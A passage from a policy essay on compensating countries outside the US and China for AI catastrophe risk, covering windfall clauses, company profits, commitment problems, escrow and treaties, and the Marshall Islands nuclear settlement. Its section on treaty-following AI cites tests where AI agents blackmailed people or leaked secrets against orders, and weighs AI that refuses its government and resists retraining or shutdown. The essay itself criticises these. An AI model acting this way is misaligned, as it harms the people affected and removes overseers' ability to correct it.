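But if a promise is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay, it is worth little to the recipients for the same reason. Divided among the 6.4 billion people outside the United States and China, $649 million is about 10 cents each. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a clause could do good without ever paying out, for instance by calming public fears about AI. That may be true, but it wouldn't compensate people for the risk. A better reply is that governments can be more patient than investors, and so can use a lower discount rate. At 3%, the same promise is worth $47 billion, or about $7 a person. This difference in valuation leaves room for a deal that both sides like, though $7 is far below the nearly $10,000 a person that would cover a 1% risk.

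### What a windfall would pay

The $63 trillion bill for a 1% risk to everyone outside the United States and China is equivalent to a permanent payment of about $1.6 trillion a year, or $256 a person, if every country needs the same 2.6% of income as Bangladesh. The next table assumes that the windfall arrives, that one company has signed the pledge, and that all the money goes to people outside those two countries.

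| Company's yearly profit | What it gives away | Per person outside the US and China | Share of the yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output ($1.1 trillion) | $10 billion | $1.60 | 0.6% |
| 5% ($5.6 trillion) | $900 billion | $140 | 55% |
| 10% ($11.1 trillion) | $2 trillion | $314 | 123% |

A windfall clause could cover the bill only if a single company earned more than about 8% of world output every year. At a profit of $1.1 trillion, far more than any company has ever made, the clause would cover almost none of it.

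An equal payment per person would meet poor countries' targets sooner, because their bills per person are smaller. Bangladesh needs about $74 a person each year for a 1% risk, and one company earning 3.1% of world output, or $3.4 trillion, could pay that. Japan would need around $850 a person, which is more than the payment in even the bottom row of the table.

The rule for dividing the money matters as much as the rates, so an adviser should not accept a clause that leaves it for later. If the 5% windfall were split equally among the 191 UN members other than the United States and China, each would get $4.7 billion. That is about a third of what Bangladesh needs, but over $400,000 for each person in Tuvalu. If the money were instead split equally per person, including Americans and Chinese people would reduce everyone else's share by about a fifth.

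The table also assumes a single winner, which favors the pledge. If ten companies each earned 1% of world output, their combined profits would match the bottom row, but together they would give away only $100 billion instead of $2 trillion. Competition at the frontier would therefore reduce what a windfall clause pays out, even though it helps customers in poor countries. A clause could fix this by setting the rate according to the signatories' combined profits, but each company would then owe more when its rivals did well.

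Uncertainty matters even more. If p is the chance of extinction and q is the chance of a windfall given that people survive, the condition for accepting the risk becomes:

(1 − p) × [q × u(c1) + (1 − q) × u(c0)] = u(c0)

To compensate people for a 1% risk, a windfall with a one in ten chance of arriving would have to raise incomes by 34%, compared with 2.6% for a certain payment. That would take about $21 trillion a year. At the illustrative rates, one company would have to earn 45% of world output to pay that much. The required sum would be larger if AI had already made people richer, because an extra dollar would then be worth less to them.

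The delay before any payout is a separate problem. Someone who bears the risk in 2027 and dies of old age in 2040 gets nothing from a windfall in 2060. A company could help by paying a modest sum each year from the day it signs, which would be worth more to most poor countries than a larger share of a distant windfall.

### What today's profits would pay

The companies that build the best models are growing fast but make very little profit. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to reports quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third as computing costs rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting effect of the company's rising value.

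Under the illustrative rates, payments begin at $111 billion in yearly profit. Anthropic's latest revenue rate is $81 billion a year, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), so it would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August. If the two companies merged and had no costs, they would owe about $100 million a year, or less than two cents for each person outside the United States and China.

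Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an exception. It made roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, mainly from advertising, so it would owe about $500 million a year, or 8 cents a person. Chinese developers are much further from the threshold. 格隆汇's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, put ByteDance's yearly revenue from its AI models at $4 billion and DeepSeek's at no more than $500 million.

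These figures could change quickly. A company with a 30% profit margin would need $3.7 trillion in revenue to reach the 20% band, which is 46 times Anthropic's revenue rate in November. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, and if Anthropic's revenue quadrupled every year, it would pass $3.7 trillion in under three years. However, no company of that size has grown so fast for so long, and Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

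Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). That valuation should already include whatever chance they see of a windfall, so by their reckoning a pledge of part of Anthropic's profits can't be worth more than $1.5 trillion today. That is 2.4% of the $63 trillion bill. Bangladesh's share of the bill alone, $490 billion, is about a third of Anthropic's valuation.

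A developer that tells an exposed country its pledge is worth trillions should have to explain why its own shareholders disagree. They may be wrong, and they value distant profits less than a patient government would. They may also expect governments to tax a windfall heavily.

### What companies have promised so far

As of December 2026, no leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

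The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got shares instead. They were worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, and rights to further shares added $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Under the restructuring, the foundation receives extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This arrangement is the nearest thing to a working windfall clause, and its advantage over the 2020 design is that the foundation already owns most of what it was promised.

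The OpenAI Foundation has given away little so far. It granted about $41 million in 2025. Over the past eight months it has approved a further $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the New York Times. The foundation's mission covers all of humanity, but it has announced no fixed share for people outside the United States. If it gave 5% of its assets each year only to people outside the two developer states, each person would get $1.30 a year.

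Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they own a tenth of the company between them, the pledge is worth $120 billion at the listing price, or a one-time payment of about $19 for each person outside the United States and China. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations, which cost it $2 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, which is not legally binding. All these donors choose their own causes. Many may well choose global health, which would help poor countries a great deal, but a government can't count donations that nobody has promised to its country as payment for accepting a risk.

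Public wealth funds would be more dependable, but their supporters usually design them for one country's citizens. In 2021 Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, which would take 2.5% of large companies' market value each year in shares and distribute the proceeds only to American adults. Anthropic would contribute about $38 billion a year at its listing price. Existing funds, such as Norway's, also invest for their own people.

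A non-developer nation with savings can buy shares in AI companies, as Norway does. It would then receive part of any windfall without needing a promise from anyone. Countries with indebted governments can't afford to buy much, and a gift of shares would matter most to them.

### Whether anyone could collect

Even a generous clause is worth little if the company can avoid paying, and the simplest way to do that would be to avoid recording a profit. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, for good business reasons. A company that keeps spending its revenue on the next model might never reach the profit threshold, even if it isn't trying to evade the pledge.

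A company could also owe less by shifting profit between years, because the rates rise with each year's profit. A company that earned 2% of world output in one year would owe $232 billion, but only $20 billion if it could spread the same profit evenly over two years. Or it might try to pay the money to shareholders as dividends before the obligation fell due. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this would be illegal if the clause were binding, because dividends must come out of a surplus that takes account of what a company owes. They would also count the profits of subsidiaries, to stop a company from hiding money there. Averaging profits over several years would deal with the timing problem. Basing payments on the company's market value would be stronger still, since few executives want to push their share price down, but a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

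Selling the technology is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price counts as profit, so a company that sold its AI for what it was worth would still have to pay. But nobody may know what it is worth. If the company sold a promising model for $500 billion to a buyer who had not signed the pledge, it would owe less than $4 billion, and the buyer could then earn $5 trillion a year and owe nothing.

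Under English law, a court might do little if a company broke its windfall pledge before the windfall arrived. The recipients would have lost only a chance of money, whereas a company that had already declared windfall profits would owe a clear debt that a judge could enforce. English courts award damages for lost chances unless the chance is only "remote speculation", and a judge might well say that about a claim that the company was about to earn 1% of world output. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but not if the company would then have to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, or if the recipients gave nothing in return for the promise. A company choosing between a certain payment and a small chance of modest damages would have a strong incentive to break the contract.

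Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic, objected more broadly in 2020 that a company with $11 trillion in yearly profit could rationally spend trillions on lawyers to escape its clause, while the people who drafted the clause might have had $10 million. He could not find a legal battle nearly as unequal. When American states sued the tobacco industry and won $206 billion, their lawyers received more than $8 billion. McDonald's won a libel case against two penniless activists after outspending them by less than a thousand to one.

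Leike's figures somewhat overstate the temptation to avoid paying, because at the illustrative rates a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, and it would not spend more than that to escape. Extra lawyers also help less once a company has hired the best ones. But $2 trillion would pay for lobbying and new legislation as well as lawyers. The company's own government would also have a reason to block such a large payment, even if a court had ordered it.

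Careful drafting could repair some of these weaknesses:

- The recipients should give something in return, so that the promise is a contract and not a gift. A country that drops a legal claim in exchange for the clause would probably meet this test, which puts it in a better position than a charity.
- The contract can name a panel of experts to decide how likely a windfall was, so that a sceptical judge doesn't have to. The company will want sceptics on the panel too.
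- The company can agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. An English court might strike this out as a penalty if the damages looked extravagant.
- The company can promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some kinds of shares as unique, so they are more likely to order a company to hand them over.

Shares are the best of these. A company could issue them to a fund for exposed countries on the day it signs, or it could issue bonds that turn into shares when its profits pass a threshold. Once the fund holds the shares, the countries don't need to sue to get them. If the company's managers refused to pay dividends, the fund could sell its shares. But as with investing in OpenAI's Stargate, a government with a large stake may become less willing to ask for caution.

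Another objection is that if the chief executive chooses the good causes, which can easily include political ones, a windfall clause takes money from millions of shareholders and gives one person enormous influence. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the shareholders' votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although a separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can in practice run the company indefinitely, and can overrule the trust if the employees agree. An exposed country should therefore ask for a clause that names the recipients, and for a seat on the body that distributes the money.

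### How a pledge could change the race

A windfall clause might also make a catastrophe less likely by reducing what a company gains from beating its rivals. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this by adding the clause to an existing mathematical model of an AI race. In this model, each company chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The fastest company wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was.

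Let L be the winner's lead in ability over its nearest rival, and let e measure how bad a company thinks it would be for a rival to win. If e is 0, the rival's victory would be as good as its own, and if e is 1, it would be as bad as a disaster. When companies know one another's abilities, the model gives:

chance of disaster = 1 − L / e

If L is greater than e, the winner can be completely safe and still win, so the chance of catastrophe is zero. The winner takes more risk when its lead is small or when companies badly want to beat each other.

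Now suppose every company pledges a share t of the prize to good causes, and let d measure how bad companies think those donations are, on the same scale as e. The clause has the effect of replacing e with a smaller number:

e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d)

Losing now matters less, because even the losers like some of what the winner's money will pay for. With L at 0.2, e at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the formula gives these results:

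| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 65% | 0% |

The second row is roughly what a company would give away at the illustrative rates if it earned 10% of world output. A pledge of that size makes little difference to the risk. To make the race much safer, companies would have to pledge most of their windfall.

Bova and colleagues find that companies would often want to make such a pledge. With two companies, e at 0.5 and a typical spread of abilities, pledging the entire windfall leaves both better off as long as d is no more than about 0.4. They lose the prize but no longer face a 23% chance of disaster. They gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. Even after they learn who is ahead, they usually prefer keeping the clause to dropping it, although the leader would like to weaken it.

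The benefit disappears if companies dislike the donations as much as they would dislike a disaster, and the pledge can even raise the risk if the winner's chief executive controls the money. Suppose companies pledge half the prize and the winner values the donations as highly as its own profits. Its rivals rate them at 0.8 because they expect the money to go to causes they hate. By the same reasoning, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 69%. Fixing the recipients in advance therefore matters for safety as well as fairness.

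The model makes some strong assumptions: that companies can make AI completely safe if they are willing to slow down, that a disaster hurts them all equally, and that the winner keeps its promise. The legal problems make the last assumption doubtful. The values of e and d are also guesses, so the model shows only the direction in which a clause might push companies.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company loses by going first. The signatories would have to include Chinese companies and any newcomer that caught up, and a single refusal would leave everyone else free to race. But even a small cut in the risk of catastrophe would be worth tens of billions of dollars to a country like Bangladesh, whether or not any company ever earned a windfall. A country with some influence over developers would do better to press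 all of them to sign than to seek a higher rate from one.

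## Making a developer state's promise hold

If a company's pledge is too small or too weak, an exposed country could ask the developer state to promise the money instead. A government can raise far more than a company and can write its promise into law. But no court can force the United States or China to pay. A deal that would help both sides can therefore fail because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop that side from doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. AI could make it unusually severe, because the success that lets a developer state pay could also leave it too strong for anyone to punish.

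### Why growing power undermines a promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used commitment problems to explain why two states may fight a war when both would prefer a settlement. Suppose a state is growing stronger and promises its neighbour that it will keep its demands modest. Once the rising state is stronger, it can make its neighbour accept larger demands, so it will. The neighbour can foresee this and may attack while it still has a chance. War can break out this way even if each state understands the other's motives perfectly.

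A concession can cause the same trouble if it strengthens the side that receives it. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns were reluctant largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. A country that drops a legal claim against a developer state, or helps it stop relying on foreign data centres, would likewise have less to bargain with in later negotiations.

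Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) applies similar reasoning to politics within a country. If the Coase theorem worked there, citizens could pay a bad ruler to leave office, and everyone would gain. But if the citizens pay first, the ruler can stay in office, and if the ruler leaves first, the citizens have no reason to pay. No outside party can enforce the deal, because none has authority over whoever holds political power.

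*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports this view. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more than others. It may therefore be worth finding ways for a developer state to bind itself even if the recipient can offer no comparable guarantee.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out the most that a state about to grow stronger can credibly offer:

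most it can credibly offer = what it can hand over today + d × (B − M)

Here B is the total to be shared in the future, M is the part the state could then secure for itself by using its power, and d is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Nobody will believe a promise that leaves the state with less than M, because it could take M instead.

Suppose a country needs a payment of 60 to be no worse off for accepting a developer's risky AI project. The developer can spare only 10 today, but it will have 1,000 if the project succeeds, so it promises to pay 60 then. If it broke the promise today, it would lose 100 in trade and allies. By the time the payment is due, it will be so far ahead that it would lose only 20, so it will prefer breaking the promise to paying 60.

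The country can therefore count on 10 today and 20 later, or 30 in total. Powell's formula gives the same answer if we ignore discounting. The developer could secure 980 of its 1,000 by breaking the deal, so the most it can credibly offer is 10 + (1,000 − 980) = 30. The deal fails even though the developer could later afford the price many times over.

Other countries can hold a developer state to a promise early on, when it can't pay much, but they lose that ability by the time it can pay a great deal. An adviser should therefore start by asking what the developer would lose by breaking its promise on the day the payment is due. If it would lose only 20, it already has reason to break a promise of 60, so raising the promise to 600 doesn't increase what other countries can expect to receive.

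In Powell's model, the side losing ground can fight to secure what it has, but most exposed countries don't have that option. Bangladesh, for example, can't fight the United States over AI, so the likely result of a commitment problem is a bad deal or no deal. Such a country can still refuse to trade its leverage for a promise it can't enforce.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. Two of the problems it describes apply equally to a promise to pay. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that the people in charge can change, and so can their aims, especially once they have more power than any government has had. A generous president's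 promise could fall due under a successor who considers it a waste of money.

### What extinction adds

Most protection against dangerous activities relies on holding someone responsible after an accident. A chemical company that expects to pay for a leak will spend money to prevent one, and its insurer will insist on precautions. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would survive to enforce a penalty or collect compensation. A developer state could promise every country $10 trillion if its AI destroyed humanity, knowing it would never have to pay.

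Any payment not made beforehand can therefore be made only if things go well, and by then the country has already borne the risk and can't withhold its side of the bargain. An unpaid seller can at least refuse the next order, but a developer that has succeeded may not need anything more from the country.

The timing of payment also affects how careful the developer is. Suppose again that success is worth 1,000 to it, and that a precaution would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only money, the precaution is worth 10 to the developer. If the developer owes 60 after success, the precaution is worth only 9.4, because the developer keeps less of what it protects. But if it had to pay 5 in advance for each percentage point of risk, the precaution would save it another 5 and be worth 15.

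Charging in advance for each unit of risk would require someone to measure the risk, and the developer would have a strong incentive to understate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the possibility that states would spend billions of dollars to evade inspections. Checking whether a payment has arrived is much easier than checking whether a training run was as safe as the developer said.

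Liability and insurance could still work for a smaller catastrophe, because survivors could make a claim. But the developer state would have to accept a tribunal's jurisdiction when it signed the agreement, and the tribunal would need assets it could seize.

### Cash, escrow and shares

Cash in advance is the safest arrangement because the developer has already kept its promise, but the developer can pay only what it can spare. The United States, with a national income of nearly $30 trillion, could easily pay the $13 billion a year that Bangladesh would need for a 1% risk. Covering the same risk for everyone outside the two developer states would cost $63 trillion, more than two years of American income. A single small country can therefore reasonably insist on cash up front, but a deal with the whole world would have to include later payments.

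Yearly payments protect a country less than cash in advance, because the developer can stop paying after it has taken the risk. If the developer took the whole 1% risk in the first year, paid Bangladesh for five years and then stopped, Bangladesh would have received $65 billion for a risk it had valued at about $490 billion.

Early payments are also poor evidence that later ones will follow. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to break its promise gains at least as much from looking trustworthy as an honest state does. So it will pay the same deposit.

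In escrow, the developer deposits something valuable with a third party, which returns it only if the developer keeps its promise. In the example, a deposit of 10 raises what the developer would later lose by breaking the promise from 20 to 30. But the developer has only 10 to spare, so it can't also pay the country 10 today, and the country can still count on only 30 in total.

Escrow works better when the developer can keep using what it puts up. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Suppose they were worth 30 to the developer when the payment fell due. The developer would then lose 50 by breaking its promise, so the country could count on 50 later as well as 10 today, which makes the full 60 credible.

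The chips might not be worth 30 by then, because chips age quickly and a country with powerful AI could make many more. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The original Declaration of Independence might work as a deposit, though a president seems unlikely to send it abroad.

If the developer gets its deposit back before the last payment is due, it can then stop paying. A developer with overwhelming military power might also take the deposit back by force. The host can reduce that danger by being ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack.

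Paying in shares avoids a large deposit today. If investors gave the project a one in ten chance of success and expected the company to be worthless otherwise, shares that cost 10 now would be worth about 100 after success. The country would already own them, so the developer state would not have to decide later to hand over 60. However, if the project failed without killing anyone, the country would have borne the risk in return for worthless shares.

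Shares protect an exposed country well against a dishonest company but less well against the company's government. A developer state could tax away the profits, forbid dividends to foreigners or nationalise the company. It could also move the most valuable work into a government project in which nobody owns shares. An exposed country could sell some of its shares as their price rises and put the money elsewhere. It would give up part of the possible windfall, but the developer state would find the money harder to reach.

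### Instalments, treaties and laws

*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps, so that neither side risks much before the other has done its part. For example, China might halt some of its frontier work without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke the agreement. An exposed country could renew its acquiescence one year at a time. It can't undo the risk it has already borne, so each payment should come before the risk it pays for.

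Paying in instalments can also raise the total a developer can credibly promise. Suppose the example has a middle stage, when the developer is richer than today but not yet far ahead.

| Stage | Developer can spare | Cost of breaking the promise | Payment the country can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Midway | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Far ahead | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The total is 70, compared with 30 without a middle stage. The midway payment can't exceed 40, because a developer that stopped paying then would also save the last payment of 20, and the two together must not exceed the 60 it would lose by breaking the promise.

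The middle stage might last for years or hardly exist. In one of Powell's models, two states bargain over land that brings military strength. They never fight as long as each transfer changes the balance only slightly, because they can keep adjusting the terms. Sudden jumps can lead to war. In Powell's model of a rising power, if war would destroy a fifth of what two patient states are disputing, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make the other attack. If AI research done by AI took a developer from slightly ahead to far ahead within months, yearly instalments might miss the middle stage altogether.

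Treaties state what each side owes and legally bind later governments. A government that breaks one may find it harder to sign another. But governments can withdraw from treaties, and legislators still have to vote for the money. One US Congress can't bind another, although a later Congress would have to repeal a dedicated tax or trust fund openly. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might care more about keeping a promise to Bangladesh than to an adversary, but breaking it would still save them money.

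A treaty can make the penalty automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a single country's veto couldn't protect Iran. Similarly, a payment treaty could require that if a developer state stopped paying, every other member would raise its taxes on that state's AI services unless they jointly agreed not to. This would work only if the members traded enough with the developer state for the tax to hurt and were willing to collect it.

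### Supplies to withhold and assets to disable

The research organisation Forethought has published a more confrontational plan for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and looks for ways to stop the United States from leaving these countries behind. The plan is about national sovereignty and access to AI, but the leverage it describes could also support a promise to pay.

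The United States needs chips and chipmaking machines from its allies to stay ahead of China. Under the plan, the allies would keep supplying them in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell to China instead. They would also host American data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and use AI widely, so that cutting them off would be more expensive for the companies.

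This leverage might last because AI creates most of its value in combination with things like factories, workers and practical knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. In the example, if the developer still depended on foreign supplies when the payment fell due, breaking its promise might cost it 60 instead of 20, so it would pay in full.

Forethought concedes that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments currently consider. The threat could provoke American retaliation, and carrying it out would help another developer state to race. Developer states may also stop depending on foreign suppliers once AI and robots can build chip factories at home, so Forethought urges middle powers to press their demands early. Few poor countries have anything comparable to withhold. Bangladesh would need a supplier such as Japan or Taiwan to make payment to Bangladesh one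 of its own conditions, and to insist on it even when doing so hurt the supplier's own interests.

A more extreme part of the plan would give allies kill switches for American data centres. If the United States stopped sharing its AI, the allies could destroy the machines that run it. The more valuable AI became, the more the United States would lose by breaking the agreement, which would overcome the main weakness of a fixed deposit.

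However, the United States would have to allow foreigners to wreck some of its most valuable property, and a hacker or a false alarm could set off the switch. The allies would need to check that it still worked and that no data centres were beyond its reach. They would also have to be willing to use it. Nobody would believe that Bangladesh would destroy American data centres over a missed payment, since the retaliation would be far worse than losing the money. An automatic switch would remove that doubt, but nobody could stop it after a mistake.

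A country that hosts data centres has a milder option, which is to cut off their electricity or seize the chips. This threat is easier to believe because the damage is smaller and partly reversible. A developer can weaken the threat by keeping its most important work at home.

The developer could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. For AI, this could mean giving other states advanced models and enough chips to run them. A recipient that grew stronger along with the developer would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill later. But sharing chips could raise the risk of catastrophe that the recipient was paid to accept.

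### AI systems that honour the agreement

Justen warns that the usual ways of making promises credible may stop working late in the development of AI. A state with new weapons, enormous wealth and protection against nuclear attack could break almost any agreement with few consequences. Other states might refuse every deal if they believed, even wrongly, that this was coming.

One response is to build the promise into the AI itself. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that follow a government's instructions unless these would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would assess whether its goal or action was lawful under the treaty and refuse if it was not. The paper specifically mentions promises to share the benefits of AI, which a leading state could break as its lead grew. If the technology worked, such a promise could become nearly irrevocable,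 and states would need fewer intrusive inspections.

A promise to pay is harder to secure this way than a promise not to attack. A government may need its AI systems' help to attack, so their refusal could stop it, but it can withhold a payment by doing nothing. To secure a payment, the systems would have to control the funds themselves or refuse other work until the government had paid. A state would give up much more by agreeing to that than by agreeing to have AI systems that refuse to help it attack.

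Forethought's plan includes a similar device as a backup for middle powers that lose their other leverage. These countries would insist that American superintelligence refuse to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, and perhaps that it guarantee them equal access to frontier AI. The optimistic argument is that the United States would give up little, since it could still become as rich and secure as it liked.

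The pessimistic argument is that the promise would bind the United States only if it could not escape by any means, including retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one or bombing the data centres it ran on. In effect, the United States would have to hand over political and military power to AI permanently. Inspecting one training run could not prove that it had done so. Forethought compares proving this to predicting who would win a civil war.

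There are also technical obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves cite tests in which leading AI agents blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often despite direct commands not to. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal issue and decide to refuse an unlawful order.
- Anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Patell and Guest conclude that other countries would have to check for later changes as well as inspect the original.
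- Other countries would also need to know that the developer had no secret AI without these limits. That might require tracking most of the advanced chips on its territory.
- AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the promise on to the next.

The last requirement conflicts with safety, because a permanent promise would prevent researchers from correcting an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. A system that no government can retrain or switch off is close to the loss of control that exposed countries fear. A country should not accept payment for the risk of AI catastrophe if the arrangement substantially raises that risk.

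The essay *Freeing Thucydides* is more hopeful that AI could become the enforcer that states have always lacked. States have created authorities above themselves before, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. Rival powers could inspect each other's AI systems, train a new one together and keep it in joint custody, which they can't do with human officials. They could accept some uncertainty as long as the deal was better than war or defeat.

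That is plausible for the great powers, but the essay acknowledges that such a settlement would favor whoever held power when it was made. Leaders of the major powers could use it to divide the world among themselves permanently. An AI that faithfully enforced a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not help Bangladesh unless the treaty already included payments to Bangladesh.

### Reasons a developer might pay anyway

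A developer state may never get so far ahead that it can ignore everyone else. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether AI can give one country decisive power, whether the United States would be the country to get it, or how long the advantage would last. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that breaking the promise will still cost 100 when the payment falls due. A promise of 60 is then worth 30 on average, which is more than a safe promise of 20. A country that can bear the risk of receiving nothing might reasonably prefer the larger promise.

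As long as the developer needs deals with other countries, it has a reason to keep its promises, because cheating Bangladesh, for example, would make it harder to get Indonesia to sign. Reputation can't support every promise, though. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Repeated dealing doesn't help them, because the first betrayal would kill one of them. A broken promise to pay would not destroy the recipient, so reputation should work better here, but only while the developer still cares whether other countries will sign.

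Rivalry between the United States and China gives exposed countries more protection. If one developer state breaks its word, they can buy from the other and support it in international disputes. Wiaterek and Snoeij caution that this competition may concentrate power in the two rivals without making poorer countries much more independent. The rivalry also gives both developers a reason to hurry, which adds to the danger. If one of them wins decisively, the protection disappears just as the largest payments fall due.

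The most encouraging argument is that a very rich state can easily afford to be generous. Covering a 1% risk for everyone outside the two developer states would cost $1.6 trillion a year, which is more than 5% of American income today. If AI made the United States ten times richer and the bill stayed the same, it would be about half a percent. In the example, a developer with 1,000 that was willing to give away just 4% out of decency would value keeping its word at 40. It would also lose 20 by breaking its promise, so it would pay the full 60.

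Rich countries could already afford to be much more generous than they are. Most of them miss the UN's aid target, and the $13 billion a year that Bangladesh would need is less than 0.05% of American income. Greater wealth would make a payment easier to afford, but it would not make a government want to pay, and voters can replace a generous government with one that refuses. If a developer offered Bangladesh $5 billion now and $100 billion after success, with nothing in escrow and no foreign supplies at stake, Bangladesh should value the offer at much closer to $5 billion than $105 billion.

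## Checking how earlier cross-border bargains over danger turned out

Governments have promised one another money over cross-border dangers before, and we can check how much they paid. Five of these bargains concern nuclear fallout in the Marshall Islands, salt in the Rhine, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, oil under a rainforest in Ecuador, and climate change. They aren't a random sample, but the share of the promised money that was paid ranges from almost all to almost none, so they give an adviser some idea of which promises to trust.

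### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands' settlement with the United States is the closest of the five to selling acquiescence. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests there, with a combined explosive power about 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. For most of that time it governed the islands as a UN trustee, answerable to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

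In 1946 American officials asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily, "for the good of mankind", so that the United States could test nuclear weapons there. Some returned around 1970, but had to leave again in 1978 because of radiation. *Visit to the Marshall Islands* (Gaviria Betancur, 2025), a report for the UN, concluded that the islanders' consent was neither free nor informed. They could not refuse to move, and the United States kept millions of relevant documents secret until the 1990s.

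By then the islanders had settled. In the 1980s they sued in American courts for more than $5 billion. While the cases were pending, the two governments agreed on a Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986. It gave the islands independence but left their defence to the United States. Under a related agreement, the United States paid $150 million into a fund for victims, and the Marshall Islands accepted this as the full settlement of all claims, "past, present and future". American courts then dismissed the lawsuits.

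A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal decided what each victim deserved, but it had no power to make the United States pay its awards. According to Briscoe (2025), the tribunal awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for damage to property. The plan was to pay claims from the investment income of the $150 million fund. Even at a return of 8%, the fund would earn $12 million a year and take almost two centuries to cover those awards.

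The tribunal compensating Marshall Islanders for US nuclear testing ran out of money in 2009. According to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*, more than $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards went unpaid. Injured people received about three-quarters of what they were awarded, and property owners received a few percent at most.

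The settlement did allow the Marshall Islands to ask for more money if it later discovered damage that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986. The country made such a request in 2000, citing newly declassified documents. *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), explains that the clause did not oblige Congress to pay anything. The State Department concluded that the request did not meet the agreement's criteria, and Congress has never acted on it.

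The United States has spent more than the original $150 million. Its government puts the total at about $850 million, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Compacts of Free Association* (2025) cites estimates of roughly $600 million, including health care and clean-up. The United States made some of these payments "ex gratia", meaning as a favour rather than an obligation.

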